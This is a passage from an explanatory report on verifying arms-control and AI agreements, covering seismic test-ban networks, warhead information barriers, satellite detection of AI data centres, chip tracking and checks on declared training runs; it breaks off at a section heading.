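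The third test, which began in January 1995, used one data centre instead of four. Within a year, 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations. *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), from the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, reports that a single centre could handle this volume routinely, and that in well-covered regions the network detected events about as well as theory predicted. The network was less successful at locating them. The aim was to place each event within 1,000 square kilometres, which is also the largest area that inspectors may search under the 1996 test-ban treaty. NORSAR thought that this would take considerable further work.

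Recruiting countries was also harder than expected and often took technical help or money from another government. By the time the centre closed in February 2000, it had catalogued 99,212 events, more than 50 a day. It passed its software and many of its trained staff to the treaty organisation in Vienna. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the three tests formed the basis of the treaty's monitoring system. The treaty leaves governments to decide whether an event was a violation.

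### Information barriers

Unlike earthquakes, the inside of a warhead is secret. A state could prove that it was dismantling real warheads by letting inspectors measure them freely, but that would also reveal its designs. Admitting inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons is especially awkward, because nuclear-armed states have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help others build them.

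An *information barrier* is a sealed system that measures an object, keeps the measurements inside and shows only whether the object passes an agreed test. Engineers developed several for the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started in 1996. They wanted the agency to be able to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in secret shapes. A simple version would work like this, with invented measurements:

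| Test | Agreed limit | Hidden measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the plutonium of weapons quality? | Less than 0.1 gram of plutonium-240 for each gram of plutonium-239 | 0.06 gram | Pass |
| Is there enough of it? | More than 2 kg | 4 kg | Pass |

The system shows a green light if the object passes both tests and a red light otherwise. The inspectors learn that the object contains more than 2 kilograms of weapons-quality plutonium, but not that it contains 4.

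The limits have to stay fixed, because inspectors who could reset the mass limit before each reading could closely estimate the object's mass. If they knew it was between 2 and 10 kilograms, they could halve the range with each reading, and five readings would narrow it to a quarter of a kilogram. But with a fixed limit, the host could remove nearly 2 kilograms from this object and still get a green light.

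Each side also has to trust the equipment. The host worries that it contains a hidden recorder, and the inspectors worry that a hidden switch turns on the green light. One remedy is to build ten identical systems. The inspectors would choose one at random for the measurements and take the other nine apart. If the host had rigged one, the inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. The host would keep the system that had measured the secret object.

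American scientists demonstrated an information barrier to Russian specialists at Los Alamos in 2000, using a real weapon component. The Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996, ended in 2002 with a draft legal agreement and workable methods, but neither government put any secret plutonium under its rules. A Russian weapons laboratory demonstrated a similar system to American visitors in 2009.

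Britain and Norway started a joint project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help to verify their dismantlement. In the main exercise, held in Norway in 2009, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed hosts and British specialists played the inspectors. The inspectors used seals, cameras and radiation measurements to follow a mock bomb through dismantlement. The bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The two countries also designed an information barrier together, and in 2010 Britain hosted an exercise in managed access. The project showed that a country like Norway could contribute usefully without learning a weapon design. But Britain and Norway are allies, so the project was a weak test of what suspicious rivals would accept.

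### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier still requires taking a secret measurement and then guarding it. In 2014 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton University and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a *zero-knowledge proof*, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

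Their method compares a suspected warhead with one that the inspectors already accept as genuine, perhaps because they picked it from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through each object to a set of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the pattern of counts would normally form a crude picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with the number of counts needed to bring the total for a genuine warhead to 1,000:

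| Detector | Neutrons through a genuine warhead | Secret starting count | Total for a genuine warhead | Neutrons through a dummy | Total for the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,100 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| C | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,050 |

The inspectors see only the totals. A genuine warhead gives about 1,000 at every detector, as though there were nothing in the beam, so the totals contain no image of the warhead. The dummy's totals differ from this at detectors A and C. Real counts vary randomly, by about 32 either way when the total is 1,000, so the excess of 100 at A is suspicious, but the difference of 50 at C could be chance. With ten times as many neutrons, the excess at A would be 1,000 and the random variation only about 100.

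The host might try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors for the genuine warhead and another for the dummy, with detector A in the dummy's set starting at a count of 600. The inspectors therefore choose at random which set goes behind which object. If they swap the sets, detector A shows 900 for the genuine warhead and 1,100 for the dummy, which exposes the cheating. The host has an even chance of escaping detection each time, and about a 3 per cent chance of escaping it five times in a row.

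A Princeton team including Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the method in 2016. The detectors contained tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they needed no electronics that either side could tamper with. The team arranged aluminium and steel cubes in patterns and showed that the system detected changes to a pattern. This was a sound test of the principle, but it involved no nuclear material.

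Two practical problems remained. Fast neutrons pass through different forms of uranium in much the same way, so a dummy containing the wrong form might match a genuine warhead. The designers proposed adding slower neutrons that split one form much more readily than the other. In 2018, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a different method, which uses gamma rays to identify each form. The second problem was that if an honest host's staff placed a genuine warhead slightly out of line, the totals would no longer be equal, and the errors could reveal part of the warhead's secret shape.

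### What governments did with the results

| Trial | Time taken | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| Stations in Kazakhstan and Nevada | About two years | Held official joint measurements in 1988 and agreed new rules in 1990 |
| Black Sea | One day, after more than a year of preparation | Removed the weapons from surface ships in 1991, without verification |
| Group of Scientific Experts | 20 years to the treaty | Built the treaty's seismic network on its work |
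| Trilateral Initiative | Six years | Left its methods unused |
| UK-Norway exercises | Three years to the second exercise | Held more exercises, including one with the United States and Sweden in 2017 |
| Zero-knowledge measurements | Two years from proposal to demonstration | Have not adopted the method |

The seismic trials had two advantages over the warhead trials. A seismograph measures waves that have already left the test site, so the host reveals relatively little by allowing it. Governments also needed the results for their negotiations on nuclear tests. No treaty since the 1990s has limited individual warheads in storage, so nobody has had to use an information barrier to check one. New START allowed inspectors to use a simple neutron detector, but only to confirm that an object the host called non-nuclear was not a warhead.

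Long preparation can therefore help if negotiations become politically possible. When formal test-ban negotiations began in 1994, the Group of Scientific Experts already had a design and 18 years of experience. Daley takes this as evidence that rivals can test monitoring before they agree on a treaty, though he thinks an AI equivalent would need much shorter cycles.

### What a willing host leaves untested

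In a trial, the host usually wants the monitoring to succeed, or at least agrees not to sabotage it. The Soviet navy put its warhead in an exposed launcher and told the Americans which launcher held it. A navy that was cheating could shield the warhead, move it below deck or leave it ashore until the inspectors had gone. The trial showed what the detectors could do with a warhead in a known place, but not how often they would find a hidden one.

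Further successful trials only partly solve this. A system that misses 14 per cent of the kind of dummies used in a trial still has about a 5 per cent chance of correctly rejecting 20 out of 20. And inspectors cannot infer from a perfect score whether the system would detect a dummy that a weapons laboratory has spent years designing to fool it.

The United States once built deception into a trial called Field Test 34, held in 1967. American teams acted as inspectors at the destruction of nuclear weapons, and the hosts mixed fakes with the real ones. With more access, the inspectors got better at spotting fakes but also saw more classified information. Both sides were American, though, and had little to lose, whereas a hostile government would have far more time, money and motive to deceive inspectors.

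All of the warhead methods also test only the objects that the host agrees to present, so a state could bring 100 genuine warheads for dismantlement, pass every test and keep another 20 in a tunnel.

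## Finding data centres and AI chips from outside

A state could likewise open ten data centres to inspectors and keep an eleventh secret. A rival can guard against this by searching for the building, or by counting AI chips as they leave the factory and checking where each one ends up. Both methods work best against very large projects.

### What a large data centre shows

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually too big to fit indoors. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how it tells them apart from warehouses and factories in satellite images. Its researchers look for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup diesel generators beside the building, and a substation nearby. American substations are easy to recognise, but Chinese ones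 are often inside separate buildings.

The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the computers draw. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit gave the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Engineers count 3 gallons a minute as one "ton" of cooling, which removes 4,396 watts:

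144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = about 212 megawatts

Most estimates are rougher than this. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site that it puts at 100 megawatts probably draws between about 70 and 140. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Getting from power to chips usually means guessing the type of chip as well. If each chip is rated at 1,000 watts, and the rest of the computing equipment adds 74 per cent, then 100 megawatts supports:

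100,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.74) = about 57,000 chips

Other records help to narrow the range. American companies normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit shows how many there are and how powerful each one is. Free Sentinel-2 images show when crews clear the land and finish the roof. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures of between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. Data centres also need many specialised components besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests examining suppliers' records, and Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs data to follow the main components across borders.

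The first clue to a data centre's location rarely comes from satellite images. Epoch AI's researchers learn of many sites from company announcements, news reports and social media. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data centre already identified in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies to AI the kind of work that the organisation's researchers did on the Hami silo field. But a government building a secret site would not publish announcements or permits, so researchers would have to start searching without knowing which county to look in.

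Finding a data centre also doesn't show what it is for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. They suggest infrared images as a further check, because a building full of chips that are constantly running and being cooled may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. That could help distinguish it from an office block, but an ordinary data centre or cryptocurrency mine also runs day and night.

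### How much observers have located

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory used Epoch AI's data in *How to Catch a GPU* to assess how much outsiders had found by mid-2026. Epoch AI had located the facilities holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 15 per cent. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

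On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 30 and 79 per cent. This is much higher than the earlier figure, and the database has grown. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* already listed 75 sites in August. But the earlier figure was a share of chips rather than computing capacity, so the two are not directly comparable. A large new site full of the fastest chips adds more to the share of capacity than to the share of chips.

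Neither percentage is a good guide to what a rival could hide. Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites first, and most sites in its database are in the United States, where companies advertise their data centres and many local governments put permits online. It also acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing.

### A test of automated searching

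Software might search a whole country without such leads. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

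Four misses are weak evidence that small sites are invisible. A classifier that finds half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. The perfect score on large sites needs caution too. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites, but even with 30, a classifier that misses one in ten would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding them all. They acknowledge that their figure for the smallest reliably visible site, 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on this one analysis.

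They also give no false-alarm rate, which matters as much as the hits when a country has thousands of innocent buildings for every secret one. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), which tests general-purpose image models on recognising infrastructure from orbit, suggests that false alarms could be common. It scores models from 0 to 1 using F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the real examples and most of the images it flags are correct. The best model scored 0.51 on data centres, about what a model would score if it found half of them and was wrong about half of the images it flagged. A crude baseline using random features scored 0.29. No model scored above 0.2 on transmission substations. Each model received only light training for the task, so a system built to find data centres should do better.

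### What disappears as sites get smaller

The table follows the estimates in *How to Catch a GPU*, except that its top row scales up the figures for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or very large chillers | Little besides other data centres and heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Ground-mounted cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings this small: the site needs about 2,000 m², and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
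| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

An observer can see almost every sign of a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Its 100 megawatts would supply about 100,000 American homes, by the ratio in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so the grid connection alone is a large construction project. At 10,000 the project is much smaller, but the cooling equipment still looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 the observer sees a medium-sized building with a common type of chiller, because cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts. At 100 the facility fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling equipment does not help identify it.

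Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. A utility would notice a data centre drawing a steady 10 megawatts day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated capacity of 10,275 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, a data centre's load resembles those of millions of American businesses. A rival would also need access to the local utility's records. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the site. Instruments that detect vibration or noise must be placed close to the building, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a country.

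Some sites above 10 megawatts are harder to recognise than the table implies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, but it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly and produce more heat. The Mississippi search shows that an observer who knows the design can still recognise it.

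All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They also say that researchers have studied concealment too little. The disguised reactor at Al Kibar is a reason to take the possibility of hidden sites seriously.

More efficient chips will make detection harder even without deception, because outsiders can observe a site's power use and heat but not its computation. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of computer power, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in late 2028. That would cut the power per H100-equivalent from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would then need about 4.4 megawatts, which is below the size at which Clymer's classifier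 has succeeded.

### What a hidden site could do

Whether a missed site matters depends on how long the site would need to break the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous AI development, banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare are less strict. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ban at 10²⁵, and Andrea Miotti and colleagues and the physicist Anthony Aguirre at 10²⁷.

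Epoch AI rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in an 8-bit number format, which it believes most frontier training runs now use. That is about twice the rate behind the 29-day run calculated earlier, so a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, again at 40 per cent utilisation, would need about half the time:

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) = about 1.26 million seconds, or 15 days

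| Size of site in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 146 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 146 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 146 days |

The times in the table all double at 20 per cent utilisation, or at 40 per cent in the older 16-bit format, but this change is small compared with the differences between columns. The stricter the limit, the less an agreement can depend on searching from outside. Under a limit of 10²⁷, finishing a forbidden run within months would take a site of around 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is hard to hide. A site with 1,000 could break a limit of 10²⁴ in about two weeks, and outside observers would probably never find the building.

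Aguirre would also cap the speed of any single cluster, as would Miotti and colleagues. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ operations a second equals about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the 8-bit format, so observers would have a fair chance of finding a site that exceeded it. Miotti and colleagues propose a cap a tenth as high, about 5,000 H100-equivalents, and observers could easily miss a site slightly above it.

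Better algorithms shorten these times for any given level of capability. If they halved the computation needed each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take an eighth as many after three years. Ten thousand H100-equivalents could then train it in under two days, and a cheater willing to wait the original 15 days would need only 1,250. At the efficiency projected for Omaha in 2028, those would draw about 0.55 megawatts, close to the size of the smallest sites in Clymer's test. A different halving rate would only change how soon this happens. Governments could lower the threshold each year, but the rules would then cover more sites, including smaller ones.

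### Splitting a run between sites

A developer could also divide the run among ten sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each. Together they could reach 10²⁵ operations in the same 15 days if the connections between them wasted no computing time, or in about 21 days if they wasted 30 per cent of it. None of the ten would have the distinctive cooling equipment of a single large site.

Splitting a run also creates risks for the cheater, though. If a monitor had only a 10 per cent chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, it would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Each site also needs its own staff, lease and deliveries, so more people might reveal the run. But discovering one site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would prove little. Estimates cited by Koopmanschap and Barten imply that between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least that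 large.

A project split between sites may be easier to detect through its purchases than through its buildings. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million under the rules that Scher and colleagues propose. Banks already look for customers who split large payments to stay below reporting limits, and the paper suggests that auditors could look for chip purchases split in the same way. This is more convincing for a company than for a government, because a great power can afford $441 million and can keep foreign auditors away from its accounts. The paper accepts that no single tool would defeat a determined state, but argues that financial investigation, inspections, spies and satellites could do so together.

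Using ordinary computers to avoid buying AI chips would be even harder. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that China might just be able to enlist 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's computers, but could not do it secretly. It adds that if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might have to cap it or have the chips redesigned so that they could not train AI.

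### Counting chips from the factory

A hidden data centre of any size needs chips, so a monitor could track the chips instead. The method resembles accounting for nuclear material. A country's stock at the start of the year, plus what it makes and imports, minus what it exports and scraps, should equal its stock at the end. If the final stock is too small, someone may be using the missing chips at an undeclared site.

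Few industries are easier to monitor at the source than advanced chipmaking. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the scheme in *How to Catch a GPU*, monitors would record each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until workers installed it in a monitored data centre. The size of a hidden data centre matters less under this scheme, because monitors would count every chip, whether it was going to a site with 100 chips or 100,000. A secret factory is also unlikely for now, because making advanced chips requires huge, complex plants.

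American export controls show how chips can escape such a count. Since 2022 the United States has barred the sale of many advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had delivered about 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the AI computing capacity in China. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. In another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Neither case proves that all the missing chips reached China, and Epoch AI discounts both.

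The estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have exposed about a quarter of the diversion, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. As a check, its researchers also estimated sales from the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million:

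1,600,000 − 290,000 = 1,310,000 H100-equivalents

The uncertainty alone is therefore equal to about 131 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. China is not necessarily hiding such sites. Chinese law does not ban the resale of these chips, and the Chinese government could declare them under an agreement, but American officials would have no reliable record to check the declaration against. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* still treats the size of China's total stock as an open question. It tries to estimate the total by counting chips from every source, and separately by working out how much computing China's AI models need.

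China also makes its own chips, which foreign monitors can't track without its consent. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. That is far fewer than Nvidia makes, but enough for 20 sites with 10,000 chips each. Satellite photos of a chip factory don't show how many working chips it produces. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking technically sufficient, assuming every government carries it out properly. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's work, which is the hardest part for rivals.

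Even perfect tracking of new chips would not account for the ones that already exist. Governments would have to find these once, when the agreement began, or else rely on declarations. Chips hidden at that point would gradually fail, and their owner could not easily replace them. Until then, better algorithms would let the owner train more capable models on them each year.

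## Checking what declared AI chips are used for

A monitor that has traced every AI chip to a known data centre still doesn't know whether the chips are doing permitted or forbidden work. Only the state that controls the chips can reliably supply that information, and it will want to do so without revealing its models, data and methods.

### One declared run, step by step

Much of the later work on this problem starts from a scheme in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model. Suppose a company declares the run calculated earlier, 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100s over 29 days.

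The company first registers its chips. It gives the monitor their serial numbers, which the monitor compares with records from the factories and dealers.

The chips then record what they are doing. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's basic functions, interrupts each chip and copies the model's internal numbers, called weights, from its memory. It does this at random moments so that the company can't prepare. At Shavit's suggested rate of one copy per chip every ten days, the run produces about 29,000 copies.

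The company keeps the copies, and the monitor receives only a *hash* of each one, which is a short string calculated from the file. Changing the file changes the string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. Once the monitor has the hash, the company can't substitute a more innocent-looking record. The company must also keep a transcript of the run, including the training data, the settings and full sets of weights saved along the way.

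Next, the monitor picks some of the hashes and asks for the transcript that led to those weights. Rerunning the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original run, so inspectors rerun a sample. They start from one saved set of weights, repeat the training steps and check whether they get the next saved set. Suppose the transcript has 1,000 such stretches and the inspectors rerun 50, using 5 per cent of the original computation. If the company falsified 50 stretches, the inspectors have about a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If it falsified ten, the chance is about 40 per cent.

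Finally, the inspectors compare the results, which won't match exactly because small differences in how chips round numbers build up over a long calculation. So the inspectors need a test that accepts this variation but rejects a carefully forged transcript. Shavit left designing such a test as an open problem, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed it as one in 2025. The rerun also has to happen somewhere that neither side can use to steal the company's secrets.

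If the transcript passes, the monitor knows how much computation the run used, what kind of data went into it and which training methods the company chose. It can compare these with the declaration.

### How many chips inspectors need to check

A cheater could train a forbidden model on registered chips and report nothing, rather than falsify a transcript. To catch this, Shavit proposes inspecting randomly chosen chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. Inspectors would check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. A single hash that no lawful transcript accounts for is enough to expose the run.

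Take an owner with 100,000 H100s and a limit of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Copies made before a run reaches the limit prove nothing, since the owner might have stopped there. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching a run that goes on to twice the limit. Suppose the second half takes 30 days and the chips work at full speed:

Chips involved: 9.9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 86,400 × 30) = about 3,820, or 3.82 per cent of the stock

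Chance that a chip has made at least one copy in 30 days: 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) = 95 per cent

Chance that one randomly chosen chip exposes the run: 0.0382 × 0.95 = 3.63 per cent

Chips to inspect for a 90 per cent chance of exposure: ln 0.1 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0363) = 62.3, so 63 chips

Checking 63 chips a month out of 100,000 is a modest task. The cheater gains little by going slowly. If the second half took a year, it would occupy only 314 chips, but the inspectors would have twelve months to find one of them. Shavit gives 771 inspections a year for that case, which is about the same monthly rate.

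More inspections are needed when the stock of chips is larger, and fewer when the run to be detected is larger. Enforcing a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would take 60 inspections a year. Detecting a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take 24,300, or nearly a quarter of the stock. Shavit also estimated the staff needed to watch the whole world for runs of about 10²⁵ operations. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections per inspector a year, the job would take about 232 people, compared with the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world now has about 20 million advanced AI chips, which would roughly double Shavit's estimate on the same assumptions, but that would still be a small organisation.

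These numbers assume that every chip keeps accurate records. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and Shavit accepts that a state with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat them. The scheme therefore depends on such an attack leaving damage that inspectors can see. The same hardware also runs climate models and other scientific work, which Shavit had no simple way to distinguish from training, so an owner would have to exempt some of its chips from the scheme.

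A monthly check may also come too late to stop people copying a finished model. Inspectors could catch a training run earlier by looking for smaller runs, but detecting runs a tenth as large takes about ten times as many inspections.

### Chips, attached devices and people

Shavit's scheme relies on the chip to record its own work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues describe six independent ways to check what chips are used for, so that monitoring could continue if one method failed. The table summarises them. Its exposure column is partly an inference from how each method works, and its cost column lists what states would have to build or pay for.

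| Approach | What it can reveal | What it exposes | What it costs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Which code, model and data a chip used | Little if the features are sound, potentially everything if they are not | New designs, and replacement of insecure chips | Some features are on sale, but not ones proven against a hostile state |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Models and data pass through the tap | New devices, and redesigned hardware for the strongest versions | Needs research and testing |
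| Sensors for power and other physical signals | How hard the chips worked, for comparison with reruns of declared work | Little from the sensor, but reruns need the models and data | Sensors and a separate trusted cluster | Needs research and testing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an insider knows about | Whatever the insider chooses to pass on | Rewards and protection | Could start soon |
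| Interviews with staff | Violations that staff admit or describe inconsistently | Anything staff let slip | Time of inspectors and staff | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Declared and secret activity alike | Secrets unrelated to the agreement | Mostly agencies that already exist | In use, but hard for others to check |

The security features in the first row include *attestation*, in which a chip signs a statement about the code it is running. Some Nvidia chips already offer this as part of *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted and hidden from the machine's owner during a calculation. Two rivals could use these features to run an agreed test on a secret model and see only the result. But each side has to trust the chip's maker. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China could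 not be sure that an American chip had no hidden functions, nor could the United States be sure about a Huawei chip.

Attached devices avoid some of this problem because they can be simple and use older, more easily inspected electronics. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version that would erase its secret keys, in part by permanently blowing fuses, if anyone tried to break in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) estimates that engineers could design and test one form of FlexHEG in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

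Methods that depend on people need no new technology, but nobody knows how often they would work. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years until an insider defected. A data centre needs fewer people than that programme did, and the government can choose them for loyalty.

Another way to check a calculation is a zero-knowledge proof, the cryptographic idea that inspired the warhead comparisons. It could show that a computation followed the rules without revealing its contents or relying on trusted chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the amount of computation needed to produce such proofs as the main obstacle. Rerunning saved stretches of a training run takes much less computation, but it catches a lie only with some probability. For now, rerunning is the realistic method for runs on thousands of chips.

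### Recording the traffic of a whole cluster

Two rivals are unlikely to agree on a processor that both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a recorder that doesn't need one. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, calculate hashes of the data passing through and send only the hashes to the monitor. The monitor could later pick any hash and require the operator to bring the original data to a secure facility. There the operator would rerun the computation and show that the output has the same hash.

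The operator will worry that the monitor's equipment is secretly sending out more than hashes. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without processing it, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the monitor. The operator can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else was sent.

The monitor, by contrast, worries that the operator will hide messages in details the hashes don't cover, such as the timing of data packets. The recorder therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and replaces freely chosen numbers in their headers with random ones. To keep either side from choosing the random numbers, each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

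Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 *tokens*, or pieces of words, a second. With very wasteful packaging, the monitor would store 200 million gigabytes of hashes a year and the operator 1,260 million gigabytes of original data. Hard disks for the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. The monitor would need to check only a small sample of the records. If the operator misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were.

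The team also calculated how much the hashes could give away. If each hash covered one token, the monitor could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary, match the results and read every answer. Longer passages are harder to guess. A chip made for mining bitcoin can calculate about 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If an attacker considers only the 1,000 likeliest tokens at each point, that is enough to guess passages of about seven:

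1,000⁷ = 10²¹

Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or calculating each hash over many packets. This minor setting determines whether the monitor learns almost nothing or almost everything. This result comes from a calculation, not a test against real attackers, and length alone doesn't protect a stock phrase that the monitor can predict. Adding a time stamp that the monitor doesn't know would help, because identical answers would then produce different hashes.

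The recorder has a more serious weakness. Repeated calculations can differ slightly, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences in a model's output, and an operator could hide information in them. The amount is only about 0.1 bits per token, but a large cluster produces a great many tokens:

200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, the operator could smuggle out a 1,000-gigabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy serving customers and that the operator controls all the output. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this smuggling, and some developers already do this with little loss of speed.

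Even then, the recorder would detect only the export of results. An operator could still train a forbidden model and keep it inside the data centre, or send data out undetected by a hidden cable or radio. The recorder is also still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but their simulation handled only 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre connection carries 100 billion.

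### What the electricity supply shows

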